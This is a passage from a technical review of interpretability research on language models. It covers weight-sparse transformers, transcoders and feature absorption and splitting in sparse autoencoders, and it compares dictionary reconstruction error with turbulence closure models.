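Turner and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in their choice of basis, the units between which they calculated the weights. The same computation can need many connections in one basis and few in another. Suppose each of 1,000 tokens that end words makes each of 1,000 tokens that begin words more likely by the same amount. Connecting the tokens directly takes a million weights, while connecting them through one extra variable for "a word has just ended" takes 2,000. Their transcoder also has several latents with no single meaning, and the attention heads probably mix several functions.

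The experiment shows that removing interference weights isn't enough to produce a short law from these tokens and latents, but it doesn't rule out that the model has one. The model is tiny and was still learning when training ended, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models.

### Training networks with sparse weights

Another approach is to train a network to have few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The neurons and the coordinates of the residual stream then serve as the features, so the method needs no dictionary and has no reconstruction error.

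*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short note on the same work, describes sparse weights as a straightforward way to be sure there are no interference weights. This works only if each neuron and each coordinate represents one feature. If a coordinate represents two features, every connection to it still mixes them. Gao and colleagues found that some concepts remain spread over several units that also have other functions.

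For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest set of units that could do the task while every other unit was held at its average value. At the same task loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss on Python code. One sparse model needs only 12 units and 9 connections to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then copies this information to the end of the string.

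Researchers can also use the circuits to predict mistakes. One model determines how to close a nested list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a very long list would dilute the average, and the full model did start to close long lists incorrectly.

A circuit is harder to read without knowing the task. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to the circuit. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without data from the task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) address this problem by trying to explain single weights across the full range of training text.

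Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, which is a serious obstacle. Gao and colleagues also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. And a law for a sparse model doesn't automatically apply to the ordinary models people use. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with maps that translate between their activations. In two tests, changing one unit of the sparse model and translating the change shifted the ordinary model's prediction in the expected direction, though the effect was weaker in one test than in the other.

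Other methods start from an existing model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025) further trained models of up to 7 billion parameters, reducing attention to about 0.4 percent of its connections without raising the loss. This could simplify the attention part of a feature-level law, but it doesn't address the virtual weights between MLP latents. Yan, Huang and colleagues (*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, 2026) aim to extract circuits from an ordinary model's weights without first training a sparse model.

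### Small circuits can be wrong

A small circuit that does a task well may not be the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on short English stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. He then searched for a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. He found one with about 30 units that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10. The search can evidently assemble a circuit for behaviour the model doesn't have, given enough units to choose from.

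Drori also tested how the circuits generalise. In sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", the next word should be a pronoun for the first person named. He searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Many of the 77 circuits that passed his accuracy threshold did this, and gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent in those cases, so it can't have been using that rule.

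Some units had a different role in a circuit than in the full model. One unit detected questions in its circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't show whether the sentence was a question.

Drori blames the search, not the training with sparse weights. He also set the removed units to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. He thinks using averages might have produced larger but more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues had checked that removing a circuit's units from the full model ruined the model's performance on the task. That shows the units matter, but not that they work the same way in the full model as in the circuit. A short law therefore has to pass tests on inputs that weren't used to find it.

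### Transcoders with few connections

Drori (2025), in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, earlier tried to build sparse connections into the dictionary. He trained latents for a six-layer language model with 70 million parameters, together with a mask that switches each virtual weight on or off for all texts. A penalty on the number of active connections pushes each latent to depend on only a few earlier ones. The penalty should remove connections between latents that are never active together, while keeping useful inhibitory ones.

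The result comes close to the feature-level law needed for a closed description. Each layer's latents can be computed from earlier latents through the remaining virtual weights, without error terms to correct them. But the replacement still uses attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model, and every latent can also depend directly on the stream's starting vector.

This method doesn't yet work well. Allowing more connections reduced the reconstruction error, but the error stayed high even with no connections removed, because errors built up from layer to layer. Many latents also stopped activating during training. This happened with standard dictionaries too, so sparse connections were at most part of the cause. The masks also become very large in large models, because doubling the number of latents quadruples the size of each mask.

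Many of the remaining connections made sense, but there were often too many of them. One latent, which responds to capitalised words after "of", depended on 169 earlier latents, most of which seemed to respond to "of" in different contexts. A single latent for "of" would have made the rule much shorter, but the dictionary hadn't learned one.

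## Do feature splitting and absorption mean the variables are badly chosen?

A dictionary with dozens of latents for the word "of" looks like feature splitting, in which one general latent in a small dictionary becomes several more specific latents in a larger one. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but fails to activate on some inputs where it should, and a more specific latent carries its information instead. Training for sparsity encourages both faults. They often leave the information in the latents intact, but they make the law connecting the latents longer and specific to one dictionary.

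### Why the sparsity penalty favours absorption

The word "short" always starts with S. Suppose a layer represents "starts with S" and the word "short" along perpendicular unit vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$. The activation vector is then $w_1$ for other words that start with S and $w_1 + w_2$ for "short". A dictionary with one latent per feature needs two active latents for "short". A dictionary can use just one if that latent points along $w_1 + w_2$ and the "starts with S" latent is off whenever the word is "short".

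Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that the penalty falls all the way from the first dictionary to the second. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), and let the encoder and decoder vectors of the two latents be

$$e_1 = w_1 - \delta w_2, \quad e_2 = w_2, \qquad d_1 = w_1, \quad d_2 = w_2 + \delta w_1 .$$

On "short", the activations are $z_1 = 1 - \delta$ and $z_2 = 1$, and the reconstruction is

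$$(1-\delta)\,w_1 + (w_2 + \delta w_1) = w_1 + w_2 ,$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. If a share $p$ of tokens are "short" and a share $q$ are other words in S, the average sparsity penalty is $q + p(2 - \delta)$. More absorption therefore lowers the training loss without making the reconstruction any worse. Many dictionaries force all decoder directions to have length one. In that case, full absorption lowers the penalty on "short" from 2 to $\sqrt 2$ instead of 1, which is still a saving.

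As Shi and colleagues note, the proof compares dictionaries only within this one family, so it doesn't show that the best dictionary overall absorbs. But trained dictionaries did absorb in a toy experiment. Chanin and colleagues trained a dictionary with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the dictionary recovered all four. When one feature could be active only together with another, more general feature, the latent for the general feature was inactive whenever the specific feature was active. The same happened in a slightly larger experiment with a BatchTopK dictionary, which has no sparsity penalty. It keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of inputs, so using one fewer latent on one input lets it use one more on another.

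Making features rarer wouldn't prevent absorption. Cui and colleagues prove that a dictionary can recover independent features if they are extremely sparse and their directions don't overlap positively, because almost every input then contains at most one active feature. But a word and its first letter aren't independent, because the letter is present whenever the word is, however rare the word.

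### The spelling experiments

To look for absorption in a language model, Chanin and colleagues used a task with known answers, naming a word's first letter. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples followed by a new word, and trained a linear probe for each letter on the residual stream at that word. For each letter, they picked the latent that best matched the probe, using public dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. No dictionary's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did. The letter latents in very sparse dictionaries were usually right when active but missed many words, while those in less sparse dictionaries missed fewer words but were more often active on the wrong ones.

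One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the rates of false alarms and misses, was 0.81 out of 1. But it was inactive on "short", while a latent specific to that word was active. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active as the main latent, so it contributed about as much of the S direction to the residual stream.

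Switching off the latent for "short" lowered the score of the correct letter, relative to the average of the other letters, by more than 6. No other latent had an effect above 0.5. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's "starts with S" direction from the latent before switching it off, the effect was no longer significant. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from the part of the latent that pointed along that direction.

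To measure how common this is, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the letter's own latents were inactive. They counted such a word as absorption if one other latent, at least slightly aligned with the probe, affected the answer by at least 1.0 more than any other latent did. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 35 percent of the words that the probe got right. The rates rose with the size and sparsity of the dictionary, and every dictionary tested showed some absorption, including those for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

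The count probably misses many cases, because it excludes words where several latents together represent the letter or where the general latent is weakly active. Nobody has estimated how many of the counted cases are false positives. The evidence comes from a single spelling task, and the method works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention moves information about the letter to another position after that.

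### Dictionaries of different sizes

Bricken and colleagues described splitting in 2023, using a latent for base64 text as one example. In a larger dictionary, it split into three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. The researchers suggested that a large enough dictionary might find the network's true features.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units can't be divided further. They trained eight dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstruction. Adding all such latents from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the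 768-latent one reduced the squared error by almost 10 percent, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. The remaining latents mostly repeated what the smaller dictionary already contained.

Some of the repeated latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, which splitting alone wouldn't produce. If a network represents three colours and three shapes independently, six latents are enough, but a blue square then needs two active latents. In a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, it needs only one. So sparsity can favour combining features as well as dividing them.

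To see how common combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary on the 49,152 latent directions of a first one. With 2,304 units, about four of them active for each direction, it explained 55 percent of the variance. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E, among others. This shows that many latents have internal structure, but because the experiment analysed only the dictionary's directions, it doesn't show whether GPT-2 itself represents Einstein as one feature or several.

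Small dictionaries have a different fault, called hedging. When a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, merging features that tend to occur together can reduce its reconstruction error. Using a small dictionary to avoid splitting therefore risks hedging.

### Different random seeds

Dictionaries of the same size can also disagree when they start from different random values. Barez and colleagues report that such dictionaries often share fewer than half of their latents. Leask and colleagues found more agreement, with 94 percent of the latents in one dictionary of 3,072 having a close match in another. That dictionary was small, presumably made up mostly of the frequent latents that tend to recur, and the matching rule let several latents share one match, which may explain the higher figure.

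Which latents recur across runs matters more than what percentage of them do. In a 2026 study that Shi and colleagues describe, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the recurring latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The other latents had weak effects and responded mainly to rare surface patterns in the text, but their directions tended to lie in the same low-dimensional subspaces in every run. For example, latents from two dictionaries might span the same plane but lie along different axes within it.

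Agreement depends on the training method too. Braun and colleagues found that dictionaries trained only to preserve a model's final predictions learned different latents from different seeds, while dictionaries trained to reconstruct activations were stable. Brzozowski and Chung found that one design appeared stable because every run began from the same values. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which covers four dictionary designs and three language models, concludes that good functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

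This kind of disagreement needn't affect closure. If two dictionaries describe the same plane with different axes, they carry the same information, so they can predict the next layer equally well. But the weights in their laws will differ, so researchers can't check one law against the other latent by latent.

### Nested dictionaries

Changing the training objective can remove much of the absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries that sit inside one another like Russian dolls. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, as do the first 6,144, and so on up to the full 65,536. The main part of the loss adds up the errors at all these sizes:

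$$\sum_{m} \Big\lVert x - b - \sum_{i \le m} z_i\, d_i \Big\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose that the "starts with S" latent belongs to the smallest dictionary and the "short" latent to a larger one. If both are active on "short", the smallest dictionary misses only $w_2$, for a squared error of 1. If absorption turns off the "starts with S" latent, the smallest dictionary misses both directions and its error is 2. Absorption still reduces the number of active latents by one, but it now increases the reconstruction error. This happens only when the two latents are in different groups. If both are among the first 2,048, every term of the loss includes both of them, so the loss does not discourage absorption.

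In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. It needed about one latent per first letter, while the ordinary dictionary needed three. However, its reconstruction was slightly worse (it explained 70 percent of the variance instead of 72), and it took about 50 percent longer to train.

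*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for dictionaries, supports the finding about absorption. Shi and colleagues report that going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents increased absorption in every design the benchmark covered except the nested one. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial data with known features, the latents of nested dictionaries matched the true features better than those of the other designs, although they explained less of the variance.

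The evidence that nested dictionaries separate concepts more cleanly is less secure. Bussmann and colleagues rely partly on two scores that measure how removing selected latents affects a classifier. A later audit advised against using either score. At its standard setting, one of them ranked a dictionary made of a quarter of the true features, with exactly correct values, below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't fully remove the known faults. Shi and colleagues also point out that because nesting imposes a hierarchy from the start, finding one in the trained dictionary doesn't show that the model uses it.

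### Exceptions in the law

Absorption need not create a closure gap. In the fully absorbed dictionary above, $z_1$ is 1 for words in S other than "short", and $z_2$ is 1 for "short". The original features are $f_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $f_2 = z_2$, so anything that can be predicted from the features can also be predicted from the latents.

Absorption makes the law longer, though. A neuron in the next layer that responds to "starts with S" needs one connection from the feature $f_1$. If the dictionary has absorbed that feature into latents for 500 different words, the same neuron needs connections from 501 latents, and 500 of them only cover the words on which the general "starts with S" latent fails to fire.

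Laws between two dictionaries can be even more awkward. Suppose the network simply carries "starts with S" from one layer to the next, so that $f_1' = f_1$. If the first layer's dictionary has absorbed the letter into "short" and the second layer's into "snake", the rule for the general latent becomes

$$z_1' = z_1 + z_{\text{short}} - z_{\text{snake}} .$$

Chanin and colleagues found that the letters affected by absorption varied widely between dictionaries, so mismatches of this kind are likely.

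The exceptions in this rule come from the dictionaries, not the network. In the experiment with "short", a single probe direction covered that word along with the others, and the model's answer depended on that direction. In this case at least, the latents were badly chosen variables, and the probe direction was a better one. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for absorption by comparing encoders with decoders. In the derivation above, the general latent's encoder contains $-\delta w_2$, but its decoder doesn't. They caution that such differences could have other causes.

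Absorption can lose information when features vary in strength. In another toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the general feature took different values while the specific one was on. The specific latent stayed at about 1.27 throughout. The general latent acted as a small correction, with an activation of 0.22 when the general feature's true value was 1, 0.12 when it was 0.9, and zero when it was 0.75. Below a true value of roughly 0.78, the latents therefore barely reflect the general feature's strength. That information ends up in the reconstruction error, and if the next layer uses it, there is a closure gap.

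### Splitting and the size of the dictionary

In one dictionary that Chanin and colleagues studied, "starts with L" had split into a latent for capital L and one for lower-case l. Adding the two gives back the general feature, so the split loses no information. But a later neuron that responds to the letter regardless of case now needs two equal weights instead of one. If the latents at both ends of a connection split in two, four weights replace one. Latents for combinations of features increase the number of weights even more. With 20 colours and 20 shapes, using one latent for each colour-shape pair turns 40 latents into 400, and a neuron that responds to blue needs 20 connections instead of one.

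The law therefore depends on how many latents the researcher chose to train. Coarse-grained models in physics similarly depend on a cut-off, such as the filter width in a turbulence simulation. This dependence is acceptable if a rule can convert the law from one dictionary size to another. When latents split cleanly, the rule is to add up the pieces. But Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries also contain entirely new latents and mixtures of old ones, and nobody has a general rule for converting those.

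A defender of dictionaries can reply that splitting often reveals a real hierarchy. For example, a model that has to copy text needs to tell capital letters from lower-case ones. On this view, small and large dictionaries describe the same features at different levels of detail. The reply is a good one when the split features have different effects on later layers.

But a dictionary can also split where there is no hierarchy to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues with only two true features, each a cloud of random points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best possible dictionary with two. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found that one simple property, the position of a name in a sentence, was spread over at least ten latents. These were active on small, mostly separate sets of prompts that had no obvious meaning.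 Shi and colleagues found no study showing that the pieces have distinct roles in the model. (Bushnaq and colleagues argue that their method of decomposing the weights avoids splitting, because it must work when unneeded components are removed in any combination.)

### Does the error fall as the dictionary grows?

One way to settle the matter is to measure how well dictionaries of different sizes predict the next layer. The target has to stay the same for all of them, so it should be something like the output $y$ of the next MLP, since the next layer's latents would also change with dictionary size. Let $z^{(n)}$ be the latents of a dictionary of size $n$, with the average number of active latents held fixed. The best achievable error is

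$$E_n = \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - g(z^{(n)}) \rVert^2 .$$

If $g$ can be any function, $E_n$ tests whether the latents carry enough information. If the error falls towards zero as the dictionary grows, that would mean the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. If it levels off above zero, dictionaries of this kind miss something the next layer uses, whatever their size. If it rises, that would suggest that larger dictionaries lose information, perhaps through absorption, or that they are poorly trained.

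Repeating the test with a fixed limit on the number of connections in $g$ shows whether a short law exists. The error could fall at first, as the dictionary gains missing features, and then rise as splitting spreads each effect over more latents than the limit allows. If splitting reveals distinctions that the network uses, the split latents should improve the prediction enough to justify their extra connections.

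The nearest published evidence on information is a set of measurements by Leask and colleagues. They replaced GPT-2's activations with reconstructions and measured how much of the model's performance this preserved, compared with replacing each activation by its average:

| Latents in dictionary | Average active | Squared error | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 12.4% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 6.3% |
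| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 4.2% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 3.3% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 3.0% |

Both kinds of error keep falling as the dictionary grows, but by less each time. Three successive quadruplings cut the lost performance by 49, 33 and then 21 percent. The first also allowed more active latents, which accounts for some of its gain. These figures fit either a slow fall to zero or a floor a little below 3 percent. They measure the effect on the model's final predictions when all the later layers still ran on their original neurons.

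The evidence on short laws is mixed. Chanin and colleagues tried to change which first letter Gemma 2 2B named for a word by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. This worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000, but even with 16,000 it worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. When Leask and colleagues used the single best latent to detect properties such as the language of a text, larger dictionaries did better on some datasets and worse on others. But in models trained on chess and Othello, where researchers know the true state of the board, dictionaries with 8,192 latents recovered that state better than those with 4,096.

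## Is the missing term like the one in turbulence?

Dictionaries of every size tested so far leave something out, and later layers use at least part of it. Engineers who simulate turbulent flow have a similar problem. They can rarely compute every small eddy behind a wing, so they simulate the large eddies and add a closure model, a term that approximates the effect of the small ones. If a dictionary's error could be approximated in the same way, researchers could describe a network by its features plus a correction, without going back to the neurons.

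### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose a quantity takes the values 1 and 3. Its mean is 2, and the square of 2 is 4, but the mean of the squares is 5, a difference of 1. We can't work out this difference from the mean alone, because the values 2 and 2 have the same mean and a difference of 0, while 0 and 4 have the same mean and a difference of 4. So when we average a law that contains a square, we get an extra term that the averages don't determine, which is called the closure problem.

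The Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the motion of ordinary fluids, contain products of velocities because a moving fluid carries its own momentum along. A large eddy simulation replaces the velocity $u_i$ in direction $i$ with its average $\bar u_i$ over a small region around each point, an operation called filtering. Wu and Lele (2025), in *Addressing A Posteriori Performance Degradation in Neural Network Subgrid Stress Models*, give the filtered equation for a fluid of constant density $\rho$ as

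$$\partial_t \bar u_i + \bar u_j\,\partial_j \bar u_i = -\tfrac{1}{\rho}\,\partial_i \bar p + \nu\,\partial_j \partial_j \bar u_i - \partial_j \tau_{ij}, \qquad \tau_{ij} = \overline{u_i u_j} - \bar u_i \bar u_j ,$$

where $\partial_t$ is the rate of change over time, $\partial_j$ is short for $\partial/\partial x_j$, the rate of change along direction $j$, and a repeated index means a sum over the three directions. The left side is the acceleration of the averaged flow. The first two terms on the right are the effects of the pressure $p$ and the viscosity $\nu$. The quantity $\tau_{ij}$ is the subgrid stress, the mean of a product minus the product of the means, like $5 - 4$ in the example. A coarse simulation can calculate every term except that one.

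Wu and Lele's coarse simulations have 64 grid points in each direction, compared with 1,024 in the exact simulation they use as a reference, which is 4,096 times fewer points in total.

*Subgrid-Scale Parameterization in Burgers' Equation Using Structure-Preserving Neural Networks and Entropy Variables* (2026) describes the task for a simpler, one-dimensional equation. It splits the fine-grid values into local averages and deviations from them. The exact missing term depends on both, but a closure model has to approximate it from the averages alone.

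### Eddy viscosity

In 1963, the meteorologist Joseph Smagorinsky proposed treating the small eddies as extra viscosity, since they mix momentum much as molecules do. Apart from a part of the stress that acts like pressure, his model sets

$$\tau_{ij} \approx -2\,\nu_t\,\bar S_{ij}, \qquad \nu_t = (C\Delta)^2\,|\bar S| .$$

Here $\bar S_{ij}$ measures how fast the averaged flow stretches and shears, $|\bar S| = \sqrt{2 \bar S_{ij}\bar S_{ij}}$ is its overall size, and $\Delta$ is the filter width. The constant $C$ is 0.18 in Wu and Lele's simulations. The right-hand side contains only averaged velocities, so the equation is now closed.

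The model works partly because large eddies break up into smaller ones, which break up in turn until ordinary viscosity turns their energy into heat. A coarse grid cuts this process short, and energy piles up in the smallest eddies the grid can hold. Smagorinsky's model removes energy from the averaged flow at the rate

$$-\tau_{ij}\bar S_{ij} = \nu_t\,|\bar S|^2 ,$$

which prevents the pile-up. But this rate is never negative. In a real flow, energy also returns from small eddies to large ones, a process called backscatter. At any one place it happens nearly as often as the reverse, although on average the energy moves towards the small eddies. According to Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh (2025), in *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure*, models of this type run stably but often remove too much energy, and the stress they predict has a correlation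 of less than 0.5 with the exact one.

Dynamic models, introduced by Massimo Germano and colleagues in 1991, estimate the constant $C$ during the simulation instead of fixing it in advance. They filter the coarse velocity a second time with a wider filter. The simulation resolves the eddies between the two widths, so it can calculate their stress exactly. It then chooses the $C$ that reproduces this stress, assuming the same $C$ holds at both widths. The estimate is negative in some places, as backscatter requires, but negative values tend to make the simulation unstable, so practitioners average $C$ over large regions or set negative values to zero.

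### Accurate stress, unstable simulation

A more accurate formula for the stress can give a worse simulation. If the velocity rises steadily by $a$ per unit of length, its values within an interval of width $\Delta$ have a variance of $a^2\Delta^2/12$, so the gradient of the averaged flow determines the missing term exactly. The gradient model applies this reasoning in every direction:

$$\tau_{ij} \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{12}\,\frac{\partial \bar u_i}{\partial x_k}\frac{\partial \bar u_j}{\partial x_k} .$$

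Its correlation with the exact stress is above 0.9. But in two-dimensional flow it transfers no energy between large and small eddies, and Jakhar and colleagues found that simulations using it became unstable at every resolution they tried.

They then used a regression method to search for a better formula among 930 candidate terms, including some with memory of the past, which the search never selected. Earlier searches of this kind had judged formulas only by how well they matched the stress, and had found the gradient model again. Jakhar and colleagues also required a match in the energy transfer. This led them to the gradient model plus one more term,

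$$\frac{\Delta^4}{288}\,\frac{\partial^2 \bar u_i}{\partial x_k \partial x_l}\frac{\partial^2 \bar u_j}{\partial x_k \partial x_l} .$$

The new model has a correlation of about 0.99 with the exact stress, and it reproduces backscatter and about 62 percent of the total energy transfer. Simulations stayed stable when the grid was fine enough to capture about 80 percent of the flow's enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid spins. Adding a third term raised the share of energy transfer reproduced to 78 percent but did not improve the simulations. All these tests used two-dimensional flows. The new model's extra term is the next one in a Taylor expansion, so someone could have derived it by hand decades earlier.

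### Tests before and after running the model

Turbulence researchers call a test on exact data *a priori*. They filter the results of an exact simulation, give the closure model the filtered velocities and compare its predicted stress with the true one. In an *a posteriori* test, they run a coarse simulation with the closure model in it, so each step starts from the model's earlier output.

Wu and Lele trained small neural networks, with about 24,000 weights each, to predict the subgrid stress. These are some of their results in one of two simulation programs:

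| Closure model | Correlation with exact stress | Spectral error when run |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained with one filter | 0.660 | 18.87 |
| The same with extra normalisation layers | 0.661 | 5.56 |
| The same as the first, with simpler inputs | 0.660 | 4.34 |
| Network trained with two filters | 0.636 | 4.0 |
| Smagorinsky, fixed constant | – | 16.6 |

The spectral error measures how far the logarithm of the flow's energy is from that of the exact simulation, summed over the resolved wavelengths. The first three networks perform almost equally well on exact data, but one of them has about four times the spectral error of the others when run in a simulation. The network with the lowest correlation has the smallest error. Wu and Lele caution that this measure penalizes models that remove too much energy, such as Smagorinsky's, more than models that let energy build up, such as the first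 network.

Part of the explanation is distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The first network was trained on velocities averaged over small cubes. The simulation program also discards its shortest waves to control numerical error, so the velocities the network received in use had been filtered differently. The fourth network's training data were passed through a second filter that imitates this step. Errors can also accumulate as the simulation advances, because each error changes the velocities that the closure model receives next. Wu and Lele didn't address this second cause.

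*Discovery of Sparse Invariant Subgrid-Scale Closures via Dissipation-Controlled Training* (2026) reports that some studies test learned closure models only on exact data, although good results there don't show that a simulation will be stable or accurate. Training the model inside a running simulation avoids the mismatch between exact and simulated data. Wu and Lele object that the model then learns the quirks of one program along with the physics, and probably won't work in another.

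### The missing term in a network

In a network, the features play the role of the averaged velocities, and the remainder $r$ plays the role of the small eddies. Let $F$ be what a layer computes from its input vector. Dropping the remainder changes the layer's output by

$$F(Wf + r) - F(Wf) \approx J\,r ,$$

where $J$ is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, at $Wf$. The approximation holds when $r$ is small. No published work appears to compare this term with subgrid stress, so the comparison here rests on the form of the two expressions.

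The missing terms scale differently. If a turbulence simulation averages over separate blocks, the deviations within each block cancel out in any linear term and survive only in products, so halving all of them cuts the missing term to a quarter. In a network, halving $r$ only halves $Jr$. Turbulence has a missing term only because its equations are nonlinear, but a network has one even when a layer is linear, because the layer still passes on whatever the features omit.

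A closure model for features would be a correction calculated from the features alone. The one with the smallest squared error is

$$C(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(Wf + r) - F(Wf)\,\big|\,f\big],$$

the average effect of the remainder among inputs with the same feature values. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives an input of 0 from the features and either 0.3 or −0.3 from the remainder, with equal probability. It outputs 0.3 or 0, so the average is 0.15, although the average input is 0. Adding 0.15 to the prediction halves the mean squared error, from 0.045 to 0.0225.

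If the features instead supply an input of 1, the neuron outputs 1.3 or 0.7. The average is 1, so the best correction is zero and the whole error of 0.09 remains. A closure model can restore the predictable part of what the features leave out, but it can't remove the closure gap.

### Testing transcoders in the same two ways

The clean-input protocol resembles an a priori test, because each transcoder reads the stream that the original model computed. The error-propagating protocol resembles an a posteriori test, because each transcoder reads a stream that other transcoders have already altered. This comparison is also this report's own, but interpretability researchers have raised the concern behind it. Mazur and colleagues warn that a small error in each block can compound over 16 blocks and four steps of image generation. They conclude that single-block scores can't show that transcoders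 work as replacements, so they also ran the full model without error terms.

Transcoders fail in much the same way as learned closure models. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on clean inputs and found that they damaged the model's predictions far more when they received one another's output as input. Training them on altered streams is like training a closure model inside a simulation. It has a similar drawback, because the transcoders adapt to one another's errors and do badly on the original stream.

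Varied training seems to help in both fields. Wu and Lele got more reliable simulations by adding a second filter to the training data. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the stability of their weight decomposition partly to training it with many different combinations of its parts switched off, which exposes it to patterns like those in both protocols.

The clean-input test of a transcoder isn't exactly equivalent to an a priori test of a closure model. The closure model receives only averaged velocities, but the transcoder receives the full activation vector, including everything the earlier latents miss, so it has more information than a feature-level law would have. A closer equivalent would give the transcoder only the vector rebuilt from those latents.

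A replacement model also has to meet a stricter standard when it runs than a turbulence simulation does. Turbulence is chaotic, so even an excellent coarse simulation soon drifts from the exact flow, and researchers mostly compare statistics such as the energy at each wavelength. A language model has to predict the right token for its specific input.

In both fields, getting the missing quantity's effect right can also matter more than matching the quantity closely. In turbulence, the gradient model gives unstable simulations even though it matches the stress well, while Smagorinsky's model runs stably despite a poor match. Shabalin and Piotrowski's sparsified MLPs are a little like Smagorinsky's model, since they reconstructed the layers' outputs worse than transcoders did but preserved the network's predictions better.

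### Where the comparison breaks down

A flow obeys the same law everywhere and at every moment, so one closure model can work for the entire simulation. The formula that Jakhar and colleagues found depends only on the filter width and the averaged velocities. They needed 100 snapshots of a flow to find it, partly because every point in a snapshot provides an example. In a network, each layer has its own weights and dictionary, so an 18-layer model would need 18 corrections, and finding a formula that works at one layer is no reason to expect it to work at the next.

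Small eddies also have fairly universal statistics. Andrei Kolmogorov argued in 1941 that energy passes from large eddies to small ones through so many sizes that the smallest depend little on what stirred the fluid. The approximation is worse near walls, but it explains why a simple formula with one constant is useful in such different flows.

Nobody has found a similar regularity in reconstruction errors. Engels and colleagues could predict the size of the error quite reliably from the activation, but their success at predicting its direction varied widely between dictionaries. The error may include rare features, each with its own effect on later layers. If one text mentions an obscure chemical and another an obscure composer, and the dictionary has no latent for either, a correction based on the average error wouldn't help with either.

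Turbulence researchers also know that the missing term must, on average, drain energy from the large eddies. Jakhar and colleagues used the energy transfer to choose between formulas that matched the stress almost equally well. No known quantity can be used this way from layer to layer in a network. The nearest substitute is the change in the final predictions, but measuring it requires running all the later layers.

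Finally, a dictionary doesn't remove features in order of size, whereas a filter removes eddies below a certain size. Published comparisons with physics address this point through renormalisation, which removes the finest details of a system step by step and tracks how the law for the rest changes. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) likens a larger dictionary to a finer resolution, as when a latent for scientists splits into latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer.

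But they point out that physics has a clear notion of scale, such as distance or energy, while the equivalent in a network is much less obvious. They don't accept dictionary size as that scale, because the researcher chooses it. They suggest alternatives such as the length of text that a feature depends on or the noise level in a diffusion model. Networks also lack a natural measure of which features are close together, according to a reply in the discussion of *renormalization roadmap*, an earlier post by some of the same researchers.

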